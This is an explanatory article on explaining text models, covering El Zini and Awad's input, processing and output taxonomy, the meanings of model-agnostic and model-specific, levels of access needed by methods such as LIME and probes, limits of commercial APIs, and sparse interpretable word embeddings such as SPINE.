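# Explaining text models: model-agnostic and model-specific methods at the input, processing and output levels

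## What the taxonomy sorts, and the parts of a text model it refers to

Explaining a text model means giving a person an account of how the model gets from a piece of writing to its output, which may be a label such as "positive" or the next word of a reply. For a long time, natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language, relied mostly on techniques such as rules, decision trees and logistic regression, which are explainable by nature, as Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues point out in *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (2020). Neural networks then displaced these techniques because they performed better. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic on millions or billions of learned numbers, and a person can't tell from reading those numbers why the model labelled a review positive.

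Researchers have responded with a large, disorganized collection of explanation methods. *On the Explainability of Natural Language Processing Deep Models* (El Zini and Awad, 2022) sorts them by how the explanation is produced, which part of the model it explains, and which models the method works on. The second criterion divides a text model into input, processing and output levels. Understanding these levels requires some idea of what happens to a sentence inside the model.

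### One sentence's path through a model

Before the network processes a sentence such as "This is not bad", a program cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English, most tokens match words fairly closely, according to Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), but a German title of 12 words, one of their examples, breaks into 27 tokens. We will assume that "This is not bad" gives four tokens, one for each word.

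The model then looks up each token in a table called the embedding matrix, which has one row for every token in its vocabulary. A token's row is its embedding, a vector (a list of numbers) that represents the token from then on. In GPT-OSS-Swallow, a Japanese-English model used in *What Shapes Brain Alignment of Large Language Models during Dialogue?* (2026), the table holds about 579 million numbers, because the vocabulary has 201,088 tokens and each vector has 2,880 numbers.

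The lookup ignores context, so "bad" gets the same row in "This is not bad" as in "a bad cold". *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) describes this step for a smaller model, with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and 768 numbers per vector. That model also adds a fixed vector for each position, so the numbers for the fourth word partly reflect its position. These embeddings are El Zini and Awad's input level, where the question is what the numbers mean.

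Most current language models are transformers, networks that consist of a stack of similar layers (24 of them in GPT-OSS-Swallow). Each layer does two things at every position in the sentence. Its attention part brings in information from other positions, and its feed-forward part then works on what has accumulated at that one position. Both results go on top of the vector that was already there. With the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) slightly simplified, that is

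h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + f(ℓ)

where h(ℓ) is the vector at one position after layer ℓ, and a(ℓ) and f(ℓ) are the contributions of attention and the feed-forward part. The vector h(ℓ) is a hidden state. The starting value, h(0), is the embedding.

The hidden state for "bad" starts as a row that contains no information about the neighbouring words, and at some layer it becomes a vector that can depend on "not". Typical questions for the processing level are where that happens and in what form the network stores the result. In the left-to-right models that Jurafsky and Martin describe as the most common today, the state at "bad" can draw on "not", but the state at "not" cannot draw on "bad", which comes later. Models such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, use context from both sides. In both cases, four tokens and 24 layers give 96 hidden states, or 276,480 numbers, for a four-word sentence.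 El Zini and Awad also place recurrent networks at this level, an older design that goes through a text word by word and updates a hidden state at each one.

The last step turns a hidden state into a prediction. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) gives the standard account, in which the model multiplies the final hidden state by a second large table, the unembedding matrix, to get one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. In Jurafsky and Martin's illustration, the words "So long and thanks for" lead to a probability of 0.44 for "all" and 0.33 for "the". A classifier ends in much the same way, but it scores a handful of labels instead of a vocabulary. The output-level question is why one label or word received the highest score.

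The taxonomy assigns levels by what someone wants explained, which can differ from the part of the model a method examines. A method that traces a prediction back through all 24 layers still belongs to the output level, because it explains the prediction. The border between input and processing is less clear than the names suggest. El Zini and Awad place contextualised embeddings, vectors that a network computes from the whole sentence, at the input level. On the path above, however, these embeddings are hidden states taken from one network and reused as input to another.

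### How, what and which

There are two ways to explain a model. An inherently interpretable model is built so that part of its own computation serves as the explanation. In a decision tree, for example, the branches that led to the answer are the reason for it. A post-hoc explanation is produced afterwards, for a model that already exists. This is usually the practical option for a large neural network, since the alternative, as El Zini and Awad note, is to change the architecture and retrain a huge model.

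Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim about a model that has to be checked. They use attention as an example. Several papers in 2019 cast doubt on whether attention weights, which set how much each position takes from every other, show what drove a prediction. Many researchers had until then seen the weights as an explanation built into the model.

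The three levels, input, processing and output, distinguish what a method explains. For the sentence "This is not bad", one could ask what the numbers in the embedding of "bad" encode, at which layer the negation begins to affect the representation of "bad", or why the model scored the whole sentence as positive. A good answer to one of these questions can leave the others unanswered.

The distinction between model-agnostic and model-specific methods concerns which models a method can explain. A model-agnostic method uses only a model's inputs and outputs, so it will run on a transformer, a decision tree or a commercial service whose workings are secret. A model-specific method relies on the model's internals or on its having a particular architecture. El Zini and Awad define the terms more loosely, as methods that work on any model and methods tailored to certain architectures, and this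 looseness leads to disagreements. *Interpretation of Black Box NLP Models* (Choudhary, Chatterjee and Saha, 2022) defines the terms in much the same way but lists gradient methods as agnostic, although they compute their scores through the model's internals. Both terms are still in everyday use. *Transparent AI* (2025), a white paper, repeats the distinction and adds that model-specific methods are generally more precise, as one would hope, since they have more information to work with.

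### Why text needs its own treatment

The three questions also apply to models that don't process text. Many of the methods were first developed for images or tables of numbers, and Gholizadeh and Zhou (2021), in *Model Explainability in Deep Learning Based Natural Language Processing*, say that almost all the common ones can run on text. The difficulty is in interpreting the results.

An explanation of an image classifier can mark pixels, and an explanation of a loan model can point to the applicant's income. The numbers that enter a text model, however, are embedding dimensions. Even if a method accurately reports that dimension 1,407 of the embedding for "bad" contributed 0.03 to the prediction, readers can't use that information.

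Adding up the dimensions gives one score per word, but that score doesn't show which property of the word produced it. El Zini and Awad describe a word as "a fusion of syntax, semantics, and previous context". If an explanation highlights "bad", the cause could be that an adjective stands in that place, that the word has a negative meaning, or that the vector at that position already contains information from an earlier "not".

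El Zini and Awad also note that the pixels that make up an object mostly sit next to each other, whereas the words that settle a sentence's meaning may be far apart. In "Not one of the people I saw it with thought it was bad", eleven words separate "not" from "bad", and an explanation limited to one continuous phrase will miss the connection.

Gholizadeh and Zhou, who work on model risk at the bank Wells Fargo, point out that "the importance of feature 3" has no stable meaning from one text to the next, because the third word can be anything. In a table of loan applicants, by contrast, the third column holds the same variable in every row. They also note that a word can matter by being absent, and that the joint effect of several words is hard to tell apart from their separate effects. Because of problems like these, *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) concludes that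 findings from machine learning in general do not carry over directly to text. The methods themselves carry over well enough, but their output has to be interpreted differently.

### The grid, and its empty cells

Two answers to "how", three to "what" and two to "which" make twelve combinations. Laid out as a grid, El Zini and Awad's survey looks like this:

| | Agnostic, post-hoc | Agnostic, by design | Specific, post-hoc | Specific, by design |
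|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | empty | empty | tests of what contextualised embeddings encode | embeddings with sparse, rotated or dictionary-based dimensions |
| Processing | empty | empty | studies of hidden states and attention | recurrent networks with a readable structure (no transformers) |
| Output | methods that change the input and watch the prediction | one work | methods that trace a prediction back through a given architecture | one work |

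Four cells are empty, all of them model-agnostic. El Zini and Awad classify every approach they cover at the input level as model-specific, along with every approach in their chapters on recurrent networks and transformers. This follows from the definition above, because embeddings and hidden states are internal to the model and a model-agnostic method uses only inputs and outputs. More research will therefore not fill these cells unless the definitions change.

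For someone with a model to explain, the grid's most useful feature is that it shows which methods their access to the model allows. A person who can only send text to a model and read the reply is limited to the bottom row. Researchers face the same limit. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) examines internal vectors of 1,600 to 5,376 numbers in seven language models, all of which had to have public parameters.

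El Zini and Awad know of only two inherently interpretable models that explain individual decisions, one in each of the cells marked "one work". The model by Lei and colleagues explains its prediction with a short, coherent extract from the text, which has to suffice for the prediction. The model by Liu and colleagues generates explanatory phrases alongside its classification. El Zini and Awad list the first as "model-agnostic" and the second as "model-specific", although they write in the same paragraph that the second classifies "in a model-agnostic manner". If "agnostic" means using only inputs and outputs, neither model qualifies, because both require building and training a special network to get an explanation. Under that definition, agnostic methods belong in only one cell, post-hoc explanations of predictions.

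The survey also lists few interpretable designs for the models where they would matter most. Every transformer method in its processing chapter is post-hoc, which El Zini and Awad attribute to the cost of retraining models that people already use.

### Local and global, faithful and plausible

Explanations anywhere in the grid can also be local or global. A local explanation concerns one prediction, while a global one concerns the model's behaviour as a whole. Danilevsky and colleagues sorted 50 papers this way and found 46 local and 4 global. El Zini and Awad object that this misses more than 50 papers, which they discuss in their own chapters on embeddings, recurrent networks and transformers. The objection is a little unfair, since Danilevsky and colleagues said they were covering only explanations that justify predictions. But it does highlight that work on embeddings and hidden states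 tends to be global, because it mostly examines what a model has learned in general, while output-level work tends to be local. A researcher can still examine the hidden states of one particular sentence.

Local explanations can also be combined into a global one. Gholizadeh and Zhou trained a classifier to spot bad Yelp reviews, scored each word in each review for its effect on the result, and combined the scores across 20,000 reviews. "Lackluster", "pathetic" and "disappointing" ranked near the top, a sensible result that is reassuring for whoever has to approve the model. But a complete list has one entry for every word in the dictionary, as they acknowledge. A single entry per word also suits "pathetic" much better than "not", whose effect depends on what comes after it.

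The other pair of terms, faithfulness and plausibility, describes the quality of an explanation. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model computed, and plausibility is how convincing it seems to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg show how much the two can differ with the example of a text generator trained on human-written explanations and then attached to a classifier. The generator will give fluent reasons for the classifier's decisions because it was trained on fluent reasons, but nothing guarantees that they reflect how the classifier reached those decisions.

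Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may then be the worst outcome. The judge cannot detect the mismatch by reading carefully, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg add that faithfulness should be a matter of degree, since any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out.

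Recent work still uses these definitions. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) makes the same distinction for large language models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) keeps both terms and adds utility, which is whether an explanation helps people achieve their goals.

### A small example with four scores

An invented classifier gives these ideas something to work on. It takes a sentence and returns a positive score between 0 and 1. Given "This is not bad", and then the same sentence with "not", "bad" or both taken out, it returns the following:

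| Words present | Text | Positive score |
|---|---|---|
| both "not" and "bad" | This is not bad | 0.80 |
| only "not" | This is not | 0.40 |
| only "bad" | This is bad | 0.10 |
| neither | This is | 0.50 |

With neither word present, the classifier's score favors neither class. Adding "bad" alone lowers the score a lot, adding "not" alone lowers it a little, and adding both raises it to 0.80. Real classifiers also have to process sentences like this. El Zini and Awad repeat a 2018 point by Ribeiro and colleagues that "not" together with "good" may explain a negative prediction, and "not" together with "bad" a positive one, so a list of important words that includes "not" doesn't show whether "not" raised or lowered the score. In the invented example, a method that gives each word a single number has to divide a high score between two words that raise it only when they appear together.

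## Finding out what access a method needs

Anyone who can send text to the invented classifier can learn from its four scores that "not" and "bad" have a joint effect. Finding the layer where that effect arises also requires the hidden states, which the classifier's owner may refuse to share. So it helps to check what access a method needs before spending time on it. Researchers use "model-agnostic" and "model-specific" in two senses, so you can't rely on the labels alone for this information.

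### Two meanings of "model-agnostic"

*Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) defines agnostic and specific methods by their range. Agnostic methods can interpret any type of black-box model, while specific methods can interpret only one type. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (Saha, Majumdar and Mitra, 2022) defines them by access, so an explanation is model-specific if it uses information about the model's internal structure. The paper also calls such explanations "model-aware", which is the better name because it describes their use of that information.

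The two senses often coincide. A method that only sends in text and reads the answers runs on any model that gives answers. But a method can have a wide range and still need a lot of access. A probe, which is a small classifier that learns to predict a property such as part of speech from hidden states, runs on a recurrent network, on BERT or on a current transformer, because all of them compute hidden states. It is close to agnostic in range, but customers of a commercial service can't use it because they never receive the hidden states.

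Less often, a method needs no internal access but is still model-specific. One example is asking a chatbot why it gave an answer, which doesn't work with a classifier that can only return a number.

*Properties of Explanations*, a chapter of an online textbook, distinguishes translucency, which is how much a method relies on looking into the model, from portability, which is the range of models it works on. A method that only changes inputs and watches the predictions has zero translucency. According to the chapter, more translucency gives a method more information, while less makes it more portable. This trade-off seems fairly loose, since probes rely heavily on a network's internals but can be used on almost any network.

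Without separate words for range and access, a paper's examples may not fit its definitions. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) describes model-specific methods as tailored to a single architecture, then gives Integrated Gradients as an example. Integrated Gradients scores each part of an input using gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each input number changes. It runs on any network that has gradients, which is practically every neural network, so it is specific only in the access it needs. Choudhary and colleagues, who list gradient methods as agnostic, must have range in mind. In *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega (2021) require an agnostic method both to apply to any model and to use only inputs and outputs. They therefore class Integrated Gradients as specific, with "neural network" as its range.

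El Zini and Awad use "agnostic" in two senses in the same survey. Their chapter on terminology defines agnostic methods by the range of models they work on, but their chapter on explaining decisions uses the word when the model is a black box. The second sense, which concerns access, is more useful to someone with a model to explain, because a method can't be used without the access it needs, however wide its range.

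### The case for using only inputs and outputs

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) make the best-known argument for model-agnostic methods in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*. They had recently introduced LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the black box's outputs on altered copies of the input. They argued against using only models simple enough to read, such as short lists of rules.

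Sentiment analysis was one of their examples of why that is too restrictive. The vocabulary alone is too large for a short set of rules or a decision tree to be accurate, and negation makes the task harder. If the explanation is separate from the model, the model can be as complicated as the task requires.

When the explanation is separate from the model, the designer can also choose its length and form for each reader and, given some way to measure faithfulness, pick the most faithful candidate. Ribeiro and colleagues cite one case in which people considered 41 rules overwhelming and another in which a user patiently worked through 29,050. If the model itself consisted of rules, both readers would get an explanation of the same length.

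For text, the freedom to choose a representation probably matters most. An agnostic method can describe a prediction in words even though the model works on embeddings. Even a small decision tree trained on embeddings would be unreadable, because its branches would depend on things like the value of dimension 1,407.

The other two advantages are practical. A company that replaces a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) with a neural network can keep showing its staff the same kind of explanation. A designer choosing between an old model and a new one can compare their explanations directly, which is difficult if one is a set of rules and the other is a tree.

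To demonstrate this, Ribeiro and colleagues explained two sentiment classifiers on the sentence "This is not bad." One was a logistic regression on single words, which adds up a fixed weight for each word. The other was an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, with sentence embeddings as input. For both, LIME produced a bar chart with a weight for each word. The LSTM's chart gave positive weights to "not" and "bad" because the positive prediction depended on the two words together.

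The demonstration works, but it also shows a drawback of explaining both classifiers with the same kind of bar chart. A reader who sees a positive bar next to "bad" could easily conclude that the LSTM treats "bad" as praise. In the invented example, adding "bad" raises the score by 0.40 after "This is not" but lowers it by 0.40 after "This is". A logistic regression on single words cannot represent this reversal, so the bar charts leave out one of the most important differences between the two classifiers.

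Ribeiro and colleagues concede that a flexible model may use a word differently depending on the other words, so explanations of individual predictions can be inconsistent with one another, and a global picture may be hard to get. They also accept that a black box may be unacceptable in fields that require exact explanations for legal or ethical reasons. They see good reason to prefer a simple model with a few carefully chosen features when it is just as accurate. A user who notices a bad explanation can correct a readable model fairly directly but has few ways to correct a black box.

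Carrillo and colleagues add that agnostic methods can take a long time on complex models or long inputs. They also note that these methods depend on a sample of altered inputs, so a different sample can give a different explanation of the same prediction.

The 2016 argument is much weaker against a gradient method than against a list of rules. A gradient method also leaves the network as complicated as it was, and its scores can also be added up into one number per word. It still works after a switch from one neural network to another. But it can't be used to compare a neural network with a random forest, or to explain a model whose internals the researcher can't access. Being able to do both is the real advantage of methods that use only inputs and outputs, and whether it matters depends on who wants the explanation.

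### Degrees of access

Between a sealed model and a fully open one there are several intermediate cases, and different methods need different amounts. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, sort methods into six columns, which run roughly from the least information to the most:

| Column | What the method uses | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | the model's answers to queries | SHAP |
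| Dataset | all the training and validation texts | LIME, Anchors |
| Gradient | the model's gradients | Integrated Gradients |
| Embeddings | the embedding matrix | methods that rotate the embedding space |
| White-box | all weights and operations, whatever the architecture | structural probes |
| Model-specific | a particular architecture | attention, the explanations of Liu and colleagues |

SHAP uses game theory to divide a prediction among the words, and Anchors produces if-then rules. Structural probes, which look for grammatical structure in a model's vectors, appear under both "embeddings" and "white-box".

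Madsen and colleagues do not count a need for gradients or an embedding matrix as a restriction on range, because neural language models usually have both. This settles the argument about Integrated Gradients, which needs gradients but isn't tied to an architecture. The first five columns describe access, but the last, "model-specific", describes range and includes only models designed to explain themselves.

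The placement of LIME and SHAP is also open to question. According to Ribeiro and colleagues, LIME runs the model on altered copies of the input, which for a single sentence doesn't obviously require the training texts. SHAP uses Shapley values, which Carrillo and colleagues describe calculating by filling in missing features from randomly drawn instances, and that does require a dataset. On these descriptions, the two methods should swap places. The discrepancy is probably because each method has several versions, which need different data.

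Madsen and colleagues sort methods by what they need. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sort situations by what an outsider gets, with terms from security and software testing:

- Black-box access lets people choose inputs, send them to the system and analyze the outputs.
- Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as input embeddings, activations or the probabilities from which the model samples its words.
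- White-box access covers the whole system, including weights, activations and gradients, and allows people to fine-tune the model, which means training it further.

Grey-box access varies so much that a researcher can't tell from the term alone which methods will work. It can include the activations needed to train a probe, or it can be limited to word probabilities, which aren't enough. Casper and colleagues list mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal mechanisms, as unavailable with grey-box access, because in their summary they treat word probabilities as the typical case.

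They add two more kinds of access. "De facto white-box" access lets an outsider run any process on the model but not copy its parameters. In their comparison, it otherwise permits every technique that full white-box access does. So a company that wants to keep its weights secret could still let a researcher compute gradients or read hidden states under supervision. "Outside-the-box" access means information about how the developer made and deployed the system, including training data, documentation and internal test results. Methods that trace a prediction to particular training texts need this access, and querying the model can't replace it.

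Researchers who study AI audits disagree about how much access an auditor needs. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors need at least black-box access, because input-output tests still work after the developer changes the training process and their results clearly concern the system itself. Casper and colleagues reply, in effect, that the results also depend on which inputs the auditor happened to try. A developer who knows the tests could correct the outputs on those tests without fixing the faulty reasoning behind them.

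Cen and Alur accept that black-box access is sometimes too little, so their position is closer to that of Casper and colleagues than the titles suggest. For explanations, Casper and colleagues seem to have the stronger case. An auditor can test whether a hiring model treats two groups differently by comparing its outputs. But an explanation of one rejection is a claim about how the model reached it, and outputs are only indirect evidence for that.

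### Four questions that classify a method

The distinctions so far reduce to four questions about any explanation method.

1. Does it explain a finished model, or does someone have to build and train the model for it?
2. What does it take from the model: written answers, scores, hidden states, or gradients and weights?
3. Given that access, which models will it run on?
4. What else does it need, such as a dataset, human labels or a second model?

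The first two answers are enough for a label. A method is model-agnostic if it explains a finished model and takes only its outputs. The third answer catches exceptions such as the chatbot's reasons, and the fourth often decides whether a method is practical. Applied to eight cases, the questions give the following:

| Method | Takes from the model | Runs on | Also needs | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
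| LIME | a score for each altered text | any classifier that returns scores | nothing, for one text | agnostic |
| Asking a chatbot for its reasons | written replies | models that generate text | nothing | agnostic in access only |
| Omission score | a vector for the whole sentence | any model that computes one | nothing | specific |
| Probe | hidden states | any neural network | texts with labels, such as parts of speech | specific |
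| Integrated Gradients | gradients | any network that has them | a neutral input for comparison | specific |
| Relevance propagation for LSTMs | weights and hidden states | LSTMs | nothing | specific |
| Rationales (Lei and colleagues) | control over training | a two-part network built for the purpose | texts with correct answers | specific, by design |
| Generated explanations (Liu and colleagues) | control over training | a classifier with an added generator | texts with answers and written explanations | specific, by design |

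Kádár and colleagues' omission score measures how much removing a word changes the network's vector for a sentence. To score "not" in "This is not bad", they would compute the distance between the vectors for that sentence and for "This is bad". El Zini and Awad list the method as model-specific because Kádár and colleagues applied it to one kind of recurrent network. The label is right, but the reason is weak, since the same comparison works on BERT without any change. The method is model-specific because it needs an internal vector. If a researcher measures the change in the model's final score instead, the method becomes model-agnostic.

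That substitution would also change what the method explains. A word may move the sentence vector far in a direction that the classifier ignores, and then the word gets a high omission score without affecting the label. El Zini and Awad place the method at the output level, but strictly it explains a representation, which belongs at the processing level.

Relevance propagation passes the prediction back through the network, layer by layer, and divides it among the inputs. Arras and colleagues had to work out how to do this for the gates in an LSTM, which control what the network keeps in memory. Their method is the only post-hoc one in the table that is specific in both senses, because it needs the model's internals and depends on a particular architecture.

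El Zini and Awad call Lei's rationales and Liu's generated explanations "agnostic," probably referring to range again, since a developer could build either system around various kinds of network. But Carrillo and colleagues treat agnostic methods as post-hoc by definition, and Madsen and colleagues place Liu's system among the model-specific designs. Someone with a finished model would have to train a new one to use either system.

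Asking about training also reveals an inconsistency in the survey's grid. El Zini and Awad discuss several later rationale methods under post-hoc, model-specific explanations. One of them, by Bastings, Aziz and Titov, improves rationale extraction by changing the training objective. Changing the training objective means building a model, so this work belongs with Lei's system among the self-explaining designs. The survey therefore describes more inherently interpretable models for individual decisions than the two it counts.

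### What a commercial interface returns

A method can be black-box for one model and grey-box for another. In Ribeiro and colleagues' formal description of LIME, for example, the black box returns the probability that a text belongs to a class. A conventional classifier returns this probability, but a commercial language model returns words, and Casper and colleagues and Cen and Alur both treat the probabilities behind those words as grey-box information.

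In 2026, developers using OpenAI's GPT-6 models must leave out any request for token probabilities unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none", according to OpenAI's guide *Using GPT-6*. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have that setting. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, which the guide recommends for complex work, do not, so researchers cannot obtain the scores that LIME and SHAP work with from these two models.

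Switching off reasoning on one of the other models makes the scores available again, but they then apply to a mode that its users may never choose. Even if the interface returned probabilities together with reasoning, they would be difficult to use, because the model writes its reasoning before it writes "positive", and the probability of that word depends on the particular reasoning it wrote.

Developers can work around this by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. If the model answers "positive" to "This is not bad" 80% of the time, an estimate from 100 queries will typically be off by about 0.04. That is precise enough to detect the effect of removing "not" in the invented example. In a long review, however, removing one word may change the probability by only 0.01 or 0.02. Reducing the typical error to 0.01 takes 1,600 queries for each altered version of the text,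 and LIME needs many versions. Developers can't avoid the randomness by setting the temperature, which controls how varied the model's choices are, because OpenAI tells them to remove that setting too whenever reasoning is on.

Access can also change without much notice. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer reported that a request for probabilities that had worked a few days earlier now returned errors. Another developer tested four models, and all of them returned the probability of the word they had produced. GPT-5.1 also returned several alternatives, but GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-codex and GPT-5.4 gave a server error when the developer asked for two or more. A later post reported that GPT-5.4 could return 20 alternatives, while GPT-5.4-mini still failed.

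The probabilities of alternative outputs matter because most explanations of a prediction compare one possible output with another. Suppose a model continues "So long and thanks for" with "all", at a probability of 0.44. A researcher deletes "So long" to measure how much those words contributed, and the model now produces "the". If the interface gives a probability only for the word produced, the researcher can't compare the probability of "all" before and after the deletion.

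Reasoning text is restricted in a different way. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6*, the interface by default returns the model's reasoning in encrypted form when a developer has switched off storage on OpenAI's servers. The developer can't read it but can send it back with the next request so that the model can continue from it. OpenAI's developer reference also lists a setting for generating a summary of the reasoning. A summary may be enough for a user who wants a rough idea of how the model approached a problem, but a researcher who wants to delete one step of the reasoning and see whether the answer changes needs the full text and a way to make the model continue from an edited version.

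Queries to a commercial service also test more than the model. OpenAI warns that separate classifiers review GPT-5.6's outputs for misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and that they sometimes block legitimate requests. If deleting a word turns a refusal into an answer, the word may have affected the model or one of these classifiers. Casper and colleagues point out that black-box access gives no way to study such filters separately from the rest of the system. An agnostic method therefore explains the whole service. A customer may want that explanation, but it is a poor basis for claims about the language model inside the service.

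Providers that sell embeddings usually return a single vector for a whole text, from a model made for that purpose. The omission score can be computed with such a service because the sentence vector is an output, so in this case the method is model-agnostic by the test of access. A researcher can also train a probe on the vectors. However, the results apply only to the embedding model, not to the embedding matrix of the provider's chatbot.

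Neither of OpenAI's two guides describes a way to obtain hidden states, attention weights or gradients. That rules out Integrated Gradients, relevance propagation and probes of the chatbot's own layers, along with everything else in the input and processing rows of El Zini and Awad's grid. Researchers who need these methods can arrange the kind of supervised access that Casper and colleagues describe, or study a model with public weights. Cen and Alur suggest supplementing black-box evidence with related open models, but they consider any evidence that doesn't come from direct queries less conclusive. If a probe shows that an open model represents negation at layer 10, there is reason to suspect something similar in a closed model, but only queries to the closed model can test whether it handles negation the same way.

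## Explaining the input level: what the dimensions of an embedding mean

A researcher with a model's weights can print the embedding of "bad", but it is a list of several hundred or several thousand unlabelled numbers. An obvious way to label a dimension is to look up the words with the largest values on it. In *SPINE*, Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017) tried this on GloVe, a widely used set of 300-dimensional word vectors. One of the strongest dimensions for "mathematics" has "kashmir", "algorithms", "heat" and "computational" among its top words. Another has "robes", "tito", "aviation", "backward" and "dioceses". The "kashmir" dimension is also one of the strongest for "remote".

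Most work on the input level tries to rewrite such tables so that each dimension stands for something a person can name.

### Why the dimensions are unreadable

GloVe and word2vec, a similar table from 2013, are trained on large text collections, so that words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. Training compares two vectors through their dot product, the sum of the products of their matching numbers, which doesn't depend on where the axes point. Suppose "river" has the vector (1, 1) and "money" has (−1, 1). Rotating them by 45 degrees gives (1.41, 0) and (0, 1.41). Their lengths, distance and dot product stay the same, so training doesn't favor either version. Yet each word has its own dimension in the rotated version, while both dimensions in the original are mixtures. With 300 dimensions there are infinitely many rotations, and nearly all of them produce mixtures.

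An embedding may also represent more features than it has dimensions. According to the superposition hypothesis, a neural network can do this if only a few features are present at once. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, give this as the reason sentence embeddings are hard to interpret. If they are right, no rotation can give every feature its own axis.

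Similar words still have similar vectors, so a word's neighbours reveal something about it. *Explainability in Practice* (Mohammadi, Bagheri and colleagues, 2025) describes tools that show these neighbours by projecting the vectors onto a two-dimensional map. But a map with "bad" next to "awful" doesn't show which property the two words share. It also doesn't help explain the predictions of a classifier that multiplies each dimension by a weight. Subramanian and colleagues argue that explaining those predictions requires knowing what the heavily weighted dimensions stand for.

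### Sparse coding

Sparse coding replaces each dense vector with a longer one that consists mostly of zeros. It does this by building a dictionary of directions and describing every word as a sum of a few of them. The usual objective is to choose the dictionary D and the codes a(i) so as to minimise

Σᵢ ( ‖x(i) − D·a(i)‖² + λ‖a(i)‖₁ ) + τ‖D‖², with no negative numbers in a(i)

where x(i) is the dense vector of word i, and a(i) is its new vector, with one number for each direction in the dictionary. The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the original vector and the one rebuilt from the dictionary. The second is a penalty on the sum of the numbers in the code. The third keeps the dictionary small, because otherwise the algorithm could escape the penalty by halving every code and doubling every direction.

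A small example shows why the penalty produces exact zeros. Suppose the directions are at right angles, λ is 1, and the best code without a penalty would be 0.8 for one direction and 0.4 for another. Minimising (0.8 − a)² + a gives a = 0.3. The same calculation for the second direction gives −0.1, which becomes 0 because the code can't contain negative numbers. In general, the penalty here subtracts 0.5 from every value, and any value that would fall below zero is set to 0. A larger λ gives more zeros and a worse reconstruction.

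The values can't be negative because people usually describe things by the features they have rather than those they lack. Subramanian and colleagues give the example of Pittsburgh, which someone might describe by its erratic weather and large bridges, but is unlikely to describe by its lack of a Statue of Liberty. If negative values were allowed, one dimension could also stand for two unrelated things, one at the positive end and one at the negative end.

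Murphy and colleagues introduced this approach to word embeddings in 2012 with non-negative sparse embeddings (NNSE). As El Zini and Awad describe it, NNSE uses nearly the same objective as above, but replaces the third term with a limit of 1 on the length of each direction. It works on counts of how often words occur together, so it creates a new table of embeddings rather than explaining an existing one. It also needs a lot of memory.

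Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, applied sparse coding to finished embedding tables. They turned GloVe's 300 numbers per word into 3,000, of which 91% were zero. In another version, they banned negative numbers from the codes and then set every nonzero number to 1, so that a word either has a property or lacks it. They describe the ban as applying only to the codes, but their printed formula also applies it to the dictionary. The description must be right, since GloVe vectors contain negative numbers, which no sum of non-negative directions can reproduce.

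In one of their tables, a typical dimension had the top words "combat", "guard", "honor", "bow", "trim" and "naval" before the change. Afterwards, one had "fracture", "breathing", "wound", "tissue" and "relief". The sparse vectors also scored 4.2 points higher on average in word similarity and text classification tasks, and the binary ones 4.8 points higher. Making dimensions readable therefore doesn't have to reduce accuracy, at least for simple classifiers.

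### From a dictionary to an autoencoder

SPINE, the method of Subramanian and colleagues, gets its sparse codes from an autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a restricted middle layer:

z = f(x·W₁ + b₁), x̂ = z·W₂ + b₂

Here x is the dense vector of 300 numbers, z is the sparse code of 1,000 numbers, and x̂ is the reconstruction. The function f sets negative values to 0 and values above 1 to 1. Encoding a new word takes only one pass through the first formula, whereas sparse coding requires solving a minimisation problem for every word.

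The autoencoder minimizes the reconstruction error plus two penalties. The first applies to any dimension whose average value over the whole vocabulary exceeds 0.15. This alone doesn't ensure sparse codes, because a dimension meant to average 0.5 over four words could be 0.5 for all four. The second penalty therefore adds z(1 − z) for every value in every code, which is 0.25 for a value of 0.5 and zero for values of 0 or 1. In the example, it is lowest when the dimension is 1 for two words and 0 for the other two. With this second penalty, the codes were 22% sparser for GloVe and 67% sparser for word2vec at a similar reconstruction error.

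When applied to word2vec embeddings, SPINE gives "internet" one dimension with the top words "hacker", "spam" and "cyber", another with "browser", "app" and "downloads", and a third with "cellular", "subscriber" and "verizon". The word "remote" has one dimension related to villages and another related to buttons.

The number of dimensions strongly affects how interpretable and useful the vectors are. With 500, the dimensions were less coherent. With 2,000 or more, they became easier to interpret, but classifiers that used the vectors did much worse. Subramanian and colleagues point out that in the extreme case of one dimension per word, every dimension would be perfectly interpretable, but the vectors would no longer contain any information about which words are similar. Even at 1,000 dimensions, the correlation with human ratings of word similarity fell from 68 to 63 for word2vec.

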